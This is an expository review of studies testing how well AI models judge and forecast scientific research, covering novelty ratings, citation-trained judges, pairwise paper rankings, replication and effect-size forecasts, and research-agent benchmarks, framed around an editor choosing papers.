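This looks like a bias, but the study can't establish that the judges were wrong. The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses they rated, and they didn't rate the human hypotheses, so there is no human comparison between the two. The puzzles may also have contributed to the result. A model had extracted each one from the paper that proposed the human hypothesis, and because the paper's introduction leads up to that hypothesis, it may have looked like the obvious next step.

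### Research questions from real papers

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had experts compare human and AI ideas. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. They gave language models the earlier work that had influenced each paper and asked for five new research questions. AI judges then scored the generated questions and the paper's own question on originality, non-obviousness and whether they addressed a gap.

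For 50 of these cases, two experts compared the real paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They considered only non-obviousness.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

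The experts and the AI judges had opposite preferences, but choosing the best of five questions explains much of the AI judges' result. If a judge scored all six questions at random, with no ties, one of the five generated questions would score highest 83% of the time. Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, so its preference alone is not evidence of a bias towards AI ideas.

The experts usually preferred the paper's question even to the best one GPT-5.5 produced. This result is more informative, because selecting the best question should have helped GPT-5.5. However, the experts may have recognised some of the papers' questions, since the benchmark uses well-cited papers from their own field.

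The experts also agreed little on individual cases. They gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, but would have done so in about 49% by chance, given how often each preferred the paper's question. The study is therefore stronger evidence that experts generally prefer the questions behind successful papers than that they can reliably tell which of two questions is less obvious.

Writing style is unlikely to explain the AI judges' preference, because AI worded both kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the human ones from the finished papers. The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to score narrowness directly, from 0 to 3 with lower scores for broader questions, the human questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's best ones averaged 1.35. Gemini could detect the weakness,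 but gave it too little weight when asked about non-obviousness.

### Proposals on which AI judges matched experts

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges. The paper describes a system that writes machine learning research proposals, which AI judges then scored. To check the judges, two experts rated 50 proposals from nine AI systems on qualities such as clarity, specificity, soundness and impact. The two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. The three best of the five AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

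Liu and colleagues conclude that AI judges are a reasonable proxy for experts. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the average of two experts is easier to match than one expert. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third equally reliable expert should correlate with their average at about 0.63, and a perfect judge at about 0.85. The best AI judges were a little below the level expected of another expert, although with only 50 proposals the difference could be due to chance.

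### Why the studies disagree

RQ-Bench and the study of 25,139 ratings include human ideas, whereas AI systems wrote all 50 proposals in the IdeaScientist test. The IdeaScientist test therefore cannot show whether a judge favours AI proposals over human ones, because adding two points to every AI proposal would not change the judge's correlation with the experts. Liu and colleagues checked whether judges favoured proposals from their own model family, and found negligible bias in their main judge, Qwen3.6-27B. But that check compared AI systems only with one another, so it could not detect a preference for AI over people.

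The experts also rated different qualities. Anyone can tell whether a proposal is clear and specific by reading it, but judging whether a question is obvious requires knowing what others in the field have already considered. Experts and models are therefore more likely to agree about a proposal's overall quality than about its novelty. The IdeaScientist proposals were also long documents with a method and an evaluation plan, while a hypothesis or research question is only a sentence or two.

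Differences in the range of quality could have a similar effect. The nine systems probably produced both good and bad proposals. In the main IdeaScientist experiment, with the same underlying model, the systems' average quality scores ranged from 52.9 to 77.1 out of 100. A judge can get a fairly high correlation by telling strong systems from weak ones. RQ-Bench pairs a question from a well-cited paper with the best of five attempts by a leading model, and these are much closer in quality.

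The results also depend on the prompt and the model. Gemini's verdict on the RQ-Bench questions reversed when the prompt was about narrowness instead of non-obviousness. The study of 25,139 ratings used older AI models than the other two studies, so newer models may do somewhat better.

To find out how much each of these differences matters, researchers would need the same experts and AI judges to rate a mixture of human and AI proposals on each quality separately, without knowing who wrote them. The editor can do a small version of this with submissions. If the model's preference for AI ideas extends to papers, which these studies did not test, a good overall correlation with expert ratings could hide a serious bias. Suppose that AI wrote half of the 1,000 papers and that experts consider the two halves equally good, but the model scores AI papers one standard deviation higher. About 87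 of the model's top 100 papers would be by AI. The editor could detect this by checking whether the average gap between the model's scores and the experts' scores differs between the two groups.

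## Compare judgements with later citations, replications and results

Expert ratings record what scientists think of a paper today. In a few years, other researchers will have cited the paper or ignored it, and some may have repeated its experiments. The editor can then compare the model's and the referees' judgements with these outcomes, which were not available to either at the time.

### How to set up the test

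The editor first has to choose which version of each paper the model reads. A later version may contain corrections that referees asked for, or name the journal that accepted the paper. Checking the date of first submission is not enough, because a database may store the latest text under that date.

The model's training data must also end before the outcomes became public. The editor could score today's submissions with the best available model and wait, but a test against three-year citation counts would finish in late 2029, when that model would be long out of date. Scoring old submissions with known outcomes is quicker, but it requires an older and usually weaker model.

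Results can become public before publication, for example in talks and preprints, so the editor should also test for contamination. Lu and colleagues tested for it by asking GPT-4o for each finance paper's publication status. The editor can also compare the model's accuracy on outcomes from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop after the cutoff would suggest that the earlier accuracy came from outcomes in the training data rather than from prediction.

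In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had open models review papers and correlated the scores with citations five years after publication. The correlation was 0.21 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 0.14 for human reviewers. Contamination could explain this result. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, after the papers had collected those citations, so it may have recognised the famous ones. The sample also put the human reviewers at a disadvantage, because it included papers they had overrated and successful papers they had underrated, but apparently no unsuccessful papers they had rightly marked down.

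### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers has more citations. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and measure impact by citations. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and citation rates differ between fields. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own count, so a paper with 40 citations could be paired only with one that had 28 or fewer. This left 696,758 training pairs.

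Reinforcement learning trains the model by rewarding good answers. The model reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It does this eight times for each pair and gets a reward of 1 for each correct pick and 0 for each wrong one, with no guidance on what good reasoning about a paper looks like. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the eight, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If six attempts are right, the average is 0.75, so each wrong attempt counts three times as much as each right one. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from the pair.

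In the tests, the model saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to pick the right paper both times to score. Guessing at random each time would succeed on 25% of pairs, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. The table gives results for one of the larger models, Qwen3-30B.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same years as the training pairs | 728 | 66.3% | 80.6% |
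| Papers from 2025 | 514 | 71.6% | 78.2% |
| Biology preprints, a field absent from training | 160 | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| ICLR papers, compared by reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 87.7% |

On the first test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 72.7%, so this training can make a fairly small model more accurate than much larger ones. The improvement does not always carry over to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on computer science alone, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 65.8% in physics but fell from 70.5% to 63.9% in mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B improved in both.

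The 2025 papers are the closest to the editor's situation, and the gain on them was 6.6 points, less than half the gain on older papers. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, released in 2024, improved from 59.3% to 75.1%, so memory of the test papers does not explain the result. But Tong and colleagues gathered papers up to December 2025, and the citation counts seem to date from then. The training pairs could therefore reveal which topics attracted citations during 2025, which an editor choosing papers in January 2025 would not have known. A stricter test would train only on citations made before the test papers appeared.

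The test pairs were also easier to judge than most of the editor's decisions, because the editor often has to choose between papers that are much closer together. In each 2025 pair, one paper came from the most cited quarter of its subfield and the other from the least cited quarter. The ICLR test used only papers in the top and bottom tenth by reviewers' scores, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

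Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a recent, highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas, one that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 0.67.

In a vote, three language models chose the trained generator's idea over that of its untrained version for 81.5% of the papers. A generator trained with an ordinary model as its judge was chosen in 73.0% of the same kind of comparison, so a large part of the improvement did not depend on citations. Nobody carried out the ideas or asked scientists to rate them. The models' votes are weak evidence of impact, given how often AI judges disagreed with experts about the novelty of research questions.

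### What citations measure

Researchers may cite a paper because they built on it, used its dataset, want to criticise it or are following a convention. The pancreatic cancer paper could collect hundreds of citations for its exciting claim, and then more from researchers explaining why the test fails. An AI judge could predict all of these citations correctly without giving the editor any information about whether the paper is sound.

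Important papers can also go unnoticed for a long time. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A judge that recognised their importance would have looked wrong by the citation counts of the next three decades. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling how citations build up over time, but such a model could only learn from papers that somebody eventually noticed.

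Attention also attracts more attention, which makes success partly a matter of luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", and participants saw only the download counts from their own world.

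All eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so any difference in a song's success came from chance and people following one another. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. When people could see the download counts, popular songs were more popular and success was harder to predict. Both effects grew when the website listed the songs in order of downloads. The songs people liked best without social influence rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, so quality still mattered somewhat.

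Scientists see citation counts too, and may read a paper because others cite it. If the same papers started again in eight copies of a scientific field, their citation counts would probably differ between copies. The correlation between copies would set a ceiling for any judge of quality, as the correlation between two NeurIPS committees does. Nobody can rerun a field, so nobody knows how high this ceiling is. The ceiling may be one reason reviewers' scores at NeurIPS in 2014 hardly correlated with the later citations of accepted papers.

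A judge trained on citations may also learn to prefer conventional work. Akella and colleagues used a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier research it built on. Reviewers' scores correlated with this index at −0.09, and gpt-oss-120b's at −0.21. The model predicted citations better than the reviewers did, but it also marked disruptive papers down more.

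### Papers chosen by pairwise comparison

An ordinary model can also pick papers that go on to be well cited, without any training on citations. In *From Replication to Redesign* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024 two at a time. They turned the winners into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every paper a strength θ and sets the chance that paper i beats paper j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Two papers of equal strength each win half the time, and a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. The ranking uses the strengths that best explain all the observed results.

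Zhang and colleagues accepted as many papers from the top of this ranking as ICLR had accepted, and compared the average citations.

| Method of selection | Average citations |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 20.00 |
| Pairwise comparisons, with ICLR's mix of research areas | 18.97 |
| ICLR's decisions | 19.36 |
| Ratings of single papers by the same model | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 8.56 |

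The model ranked papers much better when it compared them in pairs than when it scored them one at a time, because it gave most single papers a 6 or a 7, which left little to rank them by. Three million comparisons cost about $1,350, so an editor could afford to compare 1,000 submissions in the same way.

The model's narrow lead over ICLR is not meaningful. ICLR accepted 2,235 papers, so a lead of 0.64 citations per paper amounts to about 1,430 citations in total, which one famous paper could supply. The lead also disappeared when the model had to accept the same share of papers from each research area. However, the comparison favoured ICLR's choices, because acceptance itself brings a paper publicity.

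The model and ICLR accepted quite different papers, though the averages for the two selections were similar. The model accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR accepted. Zhang and colleagues describe this as roughly on a par with the two NeurIPS committees in 2021, which agreed on about half of the accepted papers. But ICLR accepted 31% of submissions, so a random selection of the same size would have included 31% of its accepted papers, compared with 22.7% at NeurIPS. After allowing for chance, the model and ICLR agreed less than half as strongly as the two committees did.

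The model's choices were also less varied. It accepted 12% of learning theory papers, compared with ICLR's 50%, and 56% of robotics papers, compared with ICLR's 32%. Zhang and colleagues measured topic novelty by how different a paper's abstract was from the most similar abstract at the same conference. By this measure, the model's top papers were less novel than the human choices at three of the five conferences tested, and the differences at the other two were not statistically significant. This suggests that the model tended to choose papers on crowded topics, although an unusual abstract is not necessarily original.

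Ten institutions produced 37.2% of the papers the model ranked highest at ICLR 2024, compared with 26.7% of those that people chose. The prompt had no field for authors or affiliations, so the model may have responded to something else that these institutions' papers share, such as their topics or the scale of their experiments. The papers might also have been better. Citation counts cannot show whether they were, because well-known institutions attract citations partly through their reputation. An editor who used such a ranking should check which fields and institutions it favours, even if its top papers are well cited on average.

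### Forecasts of what researchers do next

Some researchers test a model's taste by asking it to predict what a field will work on, rather than which papers the field will cite. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads recent papers on a machine learning topic and proposes five ideas. An AI judge then checks whether any paper from roughly the next three months closely matches one of those ideas in both problem and method. The benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 topics at 12 cutoff dates, for a total of 624 cases.

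Given a summary of recent papers, GPT-4.1 produced at least one idea that matched a later paper in 75.6% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did so in 94.9%. But the smaller model's ideas were broader, and broad ideas are easier to match. A prediction that researchers will "use feedback to improve reasoning", for example, is almost certain to be right. When another model rated how general the ideas were without seeing any later papers, the most specific group had a match rate of 20.5% and the most general group 40.6%. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the smaller model's lead came from breadth.

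In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents running six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025. They then measured how much of the work published between January and August 2026 the proposals had anticipated. They split each idea into parts, such as its problem, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to parts that papers rarely share. Human papers did not often match one another either, so the researchers used the rate at which human papers matched as the baseline. The proposals reached about 18% of that baseline on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited.

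The agents often chose the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same approaches. The agents may have poor taste, but the researchers also had more information. They had usually run their experiments before writing their papers and could drop an approach that failed, whereas the agents had only a plan. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, so stronger models may do better.

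Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers score 96 of the proposals and 96 of the human papers without being told which were which. Proposals that matched a human paper had an average overall rating of 39.2 out of 100, and unmatched ones had 37.9. Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed less often, scoring them 46.6 compared with 54.2 for the matched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That goes a little far, since nobody tried the proposals, and reviewers may expect familiar ideas to succeed. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the blinding mostly failed.

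A model can anticipate what researchers will work on and still propose low-quality ideas. Llama 4 Scout anticipated more human ideas than the other five models, yet its proposals had the lowest average rating, 22.5. Researchers choose topics not only for their worth but also because of available funding, cheap computing and what their colleagues are doing. If 300 groups make the same small improvement to a method, a forecast of it will be correct 300 times, while a valuable idea that nobody pursues will count as a failure. The editor can use such forecasts to see which submissions follow a trend, but a low score is no reason to reject a submission.

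### Forecasts of replication

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether its finding holds up. It comes closer than citations to testing whether a claim is true, but it is expensive, so researchers have long tried to predict which findings will replicate.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used prediction markets. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, and the final price, between $0 and $1, was the market's estimate of the probability that it would. Some markets had only software agents, some had only people, and some had both agents and human researchers. The agents, which were not language models, were trained on 402 earlier replications and used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistical evidence and its authors' records. The markets ran in April 2023,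 before the outcomes of the 30 replications they covered were public.

The agents on their own predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, and 17 did. A rule that always predicted replication would have done equally well. The final prices ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76. They differed from the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it did not) by 0.47 on average, compared with 0.48 for a fixed price of 0.67.

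People did slightly better than the agents, but there were too few cases to be sure. Human-only markets covered 15 of the findings and predicted nine correctly, counting any price above 0.50 as a prediction of success. The agents predicted eight of the same 15 correctly. Markets that combined people and agents had a lower average error than the agents alone in four of the six disciplines, but predicted only 16 of the 30 findings correctly. Chakravorti and colleagues consider the combined markets promising. These results give the editor no reason to rely on a replication score from this kind of agent, and they are little evidence of how well a current language model would do.

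### Forecasts of experimental results

Language models have done much better at predicting the results of experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In experiments like these, groups see different messages and then answer the same questions. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer after seeing each message, and its prediction was the difference between the simulated groups' answers.

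GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation does not explain it. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, an error that correlation does not measure. Its correlations were lower in a second collection, made up of 15 very large studies, though it still roughly matched pooled expert forecasts.

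*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well newer models predict the size of effects. The models had no internet access and predicted each experiment's results from the plan that economists had registered beforehand. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD), so an effect of 0.1 means that a treatment moved the average by a tenth of the usual spread between people. The table covers 862 effects from 21 papers whose results first appeared in or after May 2026.

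| Forecast | Reported end of the model's knowledge | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |

These baselines matter because most effects are small, so even a simple guess can have a low error. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 SD, compared with 0.053 SD for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's mean squared error was 39% lower than that of the average. Vivalt did not compare the models with economists' forecasts of the same effects.

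Part of the remaining error is sampling error in the experiments. Each experiment measures a limited number of people, so its result differs from the true effect by chance, and no forecast could predict that difference. For the 538 effects with known standard errors, sampling error accounted for about 0.009 of Astra's mean squared error of 0.024.

Vivalt took more care over contamination than most. Besides using the models' cutoff dates, Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled none from the papers in the study, but did recall some from papers that the search had already excluded. A model still beat the average-effect baseline after the papers it predicted best, up to about half of them, were removed. GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Astra despite a knowledge cutoff five months before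 the first of these results came out, which is further evidence against contamination.

The sample favours predictable studies, since it includes only experiments with detailed plans and results that matched the forecasting questions. These forecasts could still help the editor judge how much a result adds to what people could already have predicted, which is one part of significance. Vivalt asks what is gained from research that only modestly changes expectations. A predictable result can still matter, for instance when a government needs firm evidence before spending money, and a surprising one may be wrong.

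### Why a good forecaster may be a poor judge of soundness

A model can predict a study's result correctly without assessing its methods. Vivalt's models forecast results from a study's plan, without any data or analysis, and could have relied mostly on the effects of similar treatments elsewhere.

A sound study can fail to replicate. Researchers often make a replication large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so one in five such replications of a true finding will fail. The original result may also have been a false positive, which even careful methods sometimes produce.

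An unsound study can also reach a true conclusion. The pancreatic cancer test might work despite the study's storage problem, and a second team that stored all its samples identically would then replicate the finding. If the test does not work, a second team that used the same two hospitals could repeat the storage problem and get the same false result.

Suppose 100 of the editor's papers each claim an effect, and 60 of them are sound and 40 are not. The claim is true in 51 of the sound papers and 16 of the unsound ones. A replication succeeds 80% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. A perfect judge of soundness who predicted success for every sound paper and failure for every unsound one would correctly predict 67 of the 100 replications. Someone who knew which claims were true but ignored the methods would correctly predict 85.

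The editor who chose a model by its replication forecasts would therefore pick the one that ignored the methods. That model could still help decide which claims to replicate first, but it would pass the pancreatic cancer paper whenever the claim seemed plausible. To find out whether a model can detect the storage problem, the editor needs to use the tests with known errors and have experts check the specific flaws it reports.

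## Run the experiments that the AI ranked

Citations and replications exist only for work that other people chose to follow up. Someone testing an AI judge can create the missing outcomes by running the experiments it has judged. For example, they can measure which of two methods works better, which nobody knew before the run. Most studies of this kind are about AI research, because a computer can often run such an experiment in minutes or hours and score the result on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

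### Why low-ranked experiments must run too

Running only the experiments that the judge ranks highest saves money, but it reveals a mistake only when the judge was too optimistic and a top-ranked experiment fails. It misses any low-ranked experiments that would have succeeded.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, discuss this as the problem of selective labels, which arises when past decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases. For example, a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It warns that testing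 a model only on the observed cases can bias the estimate of its performance.

Suppose the editor can afford to rerun 80 experiments and asks the model to rank the 1,000 submissions by how likely their main result is to hold up when rerun. The editor should rerun the top 40 and a random 40 of the remaining 960. Suppose 30 of the top 40 results hold up. If 30 of the random 40 also hold up, the ranking did no better than chance. If only 10 do, the ranking is useful, but about 240 of the 960 lower-ranked results would hold up too.

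### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked which method would do better on most of the benchmarks. They took the pairs and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the training pairs and able to search older papers was right on 77% of the test pairs. Models without this training scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

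That description may be too harsh. As in the test by Tong and colleagues, the model had to pick the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. If a model contradicted itself on 30% of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean it was right on 52 of every 70 pairs it judged consistently, or 74%.

On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five researchers got 22 right (48.9%). The best researcher on each topic, identified afterwards from the same pairs, would have got 27. These results are evidently hard for people to forecast too, but 45 pairs are too few to measure the system's lead precisely.

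Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas to rule out contamination. Researchers had spent about 103 hours carrying out each idea. Using unpublished ideas also avoids a bias in published results, since researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the better method in 63.6% of them.

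The predictions were correct in 21 of 33 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%, so the result is compatible with guessing. If 21 of the 33 new ideas lost to the existing method, then always betting against the new idea would have been equally accurate.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also found that training on past results helps. A small model trained this way was right on 77.1% of pairs from public leaderboards, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But many of these pairs combine results from different papers, so a method may have won because its authors had more computing power. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing ideas only within a paper.

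### Ratings before and after the experiment

Expert reviewers had rated the AI-written ideas in a collection of unpublished research ideas above the human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether that lead would last once researchers carried out the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, so nobody could pick the most promising ones. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. The researchers ran the experiments and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

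| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on all four scores, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas had higher averages afterwards, but with only 43 ideas these differences were not statistically significant.

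Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed problems such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which weakened the papers. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

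An idea's overall score before the experiment barely correlated with its score afterwards (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas). With so few ideas, the true correlation could still be moderate, and the later scores are also opinions, from reviewers who agree with one another only to a limited extent. Even so, the result weakens any test that compares AI judges with experts' ratings of untried ideas, because a judge could match those experts perfectly and still be bad at choosing ideas that work.

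### Predict how much a change will help

Predicting the size of each idea's effect is more informative than choosing the better of two ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested such predictions on eight tasks from past data science competitions. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then read the code and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. The analysis covers 269 of the changes.

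Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the measured changes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.70. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got 69% of the directions right and had an R² of 0.13. Results varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

With a correlation of 0.70 between predictions and outcomes, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea should achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. This assumes that predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves. The top prediction is then about as many standard deviations above the average prediction as the best outcome is above the average outcome. Multiplying that number of standard deviations by the correlation gives how far above the average outcome the top-ranked idea is expected to land.

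Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes, because Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. But a good forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, since it would keep its uncertain predictions close to the average. Someone choosing an experiment needs to know how much actual change to expect for each unit of predicted change. The two slopes multiply to R², which is 0.49, so this second slope is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts a large improvement, the actual improvement is therefore usually somewhat smaller.

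Including changes meant to worsen the score also made the ideas easier to tell apart. A researcher's shortlist contains only ideas that somebody hopes will help, so the correlation would probably be lower there.

Giving a model the results of earlier experiments can improve its rankings more than switching to a better model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models that took about 172,000 hours on H100 AI processors. In five research settings, they asked Claude Opus 5 to rank experiments it had not seen. Giving it records of other experiments from the same setting raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records ranked experiments better than the strongest without them.

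Wang and colleagues also had Opus 5 choose three experiments from groups of 16. With the records, the gain lost by missing the best experiment fell by 58% on average. They could calculate this loss only because all 16 experiments in each group had been run.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices affect a research agent's results. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs but ran only one in full. Scores ranged from 0 (the worst result any agent had produced) to 1 (the best published result).

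| How the agent chose the candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates | 0.711 |
| A model also ran small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best | 0.748 |

Choosing by reading the candidates closed 42% of the gap between choosing at random and running every candidate, and choosing by pilot experiments closed 70%. The last row is a benchmark rather than a practical option, because Foster and colleagues did not count the computing time of the 14 rejected candidates against the agent.

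Testing low-ranked ideas would use less compute if unpromising runs were stopped early, but this could again leave their outcomes unknown. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs. The best models forecast smooth curves well, but no method reliably identified the runs that would eventually fail.

### TasteVal: designing a series of experiments

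Researchers usually run an experiment, learn from it and design the next one, rather than choosing from a fixed list. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models work this way on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text or making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, and the Researcher decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and the Researcher can't write experiment code, so differences in score should come from the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100.

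Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who directed the same Coder with the same computing budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. This is a demanding comparison for the models because their results are averages over several attempts.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs to reach it. The score used is the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours, and the model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another give √(8 × 0.5), or 2.

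Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude between them. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), so a result from an older model may be a poor guide to how current ones perform.

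Final scores have improved more slowly. As a multiple of the expert's score, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The newest models mainly reach the expert's level sooner, and their lead at the end of the 40 hours is smaller than you might expect from the multiplier.

Jaffe and Sherburn caution that their tasks have unusually quick and clear feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the Researcher sees a score that closely tracks the final one. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts the model was compared with had seen their scores. But much research has no such score, so the lower figure may be closer to the model's performance there.

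The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could mistake random variation for a real improvement. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

TasteVal can't show whether a model dismissed a good experiment, because the Coder runs only what the Researcher requests. It also assigns each Researcher's problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile one.

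### rTaste: running every proposal

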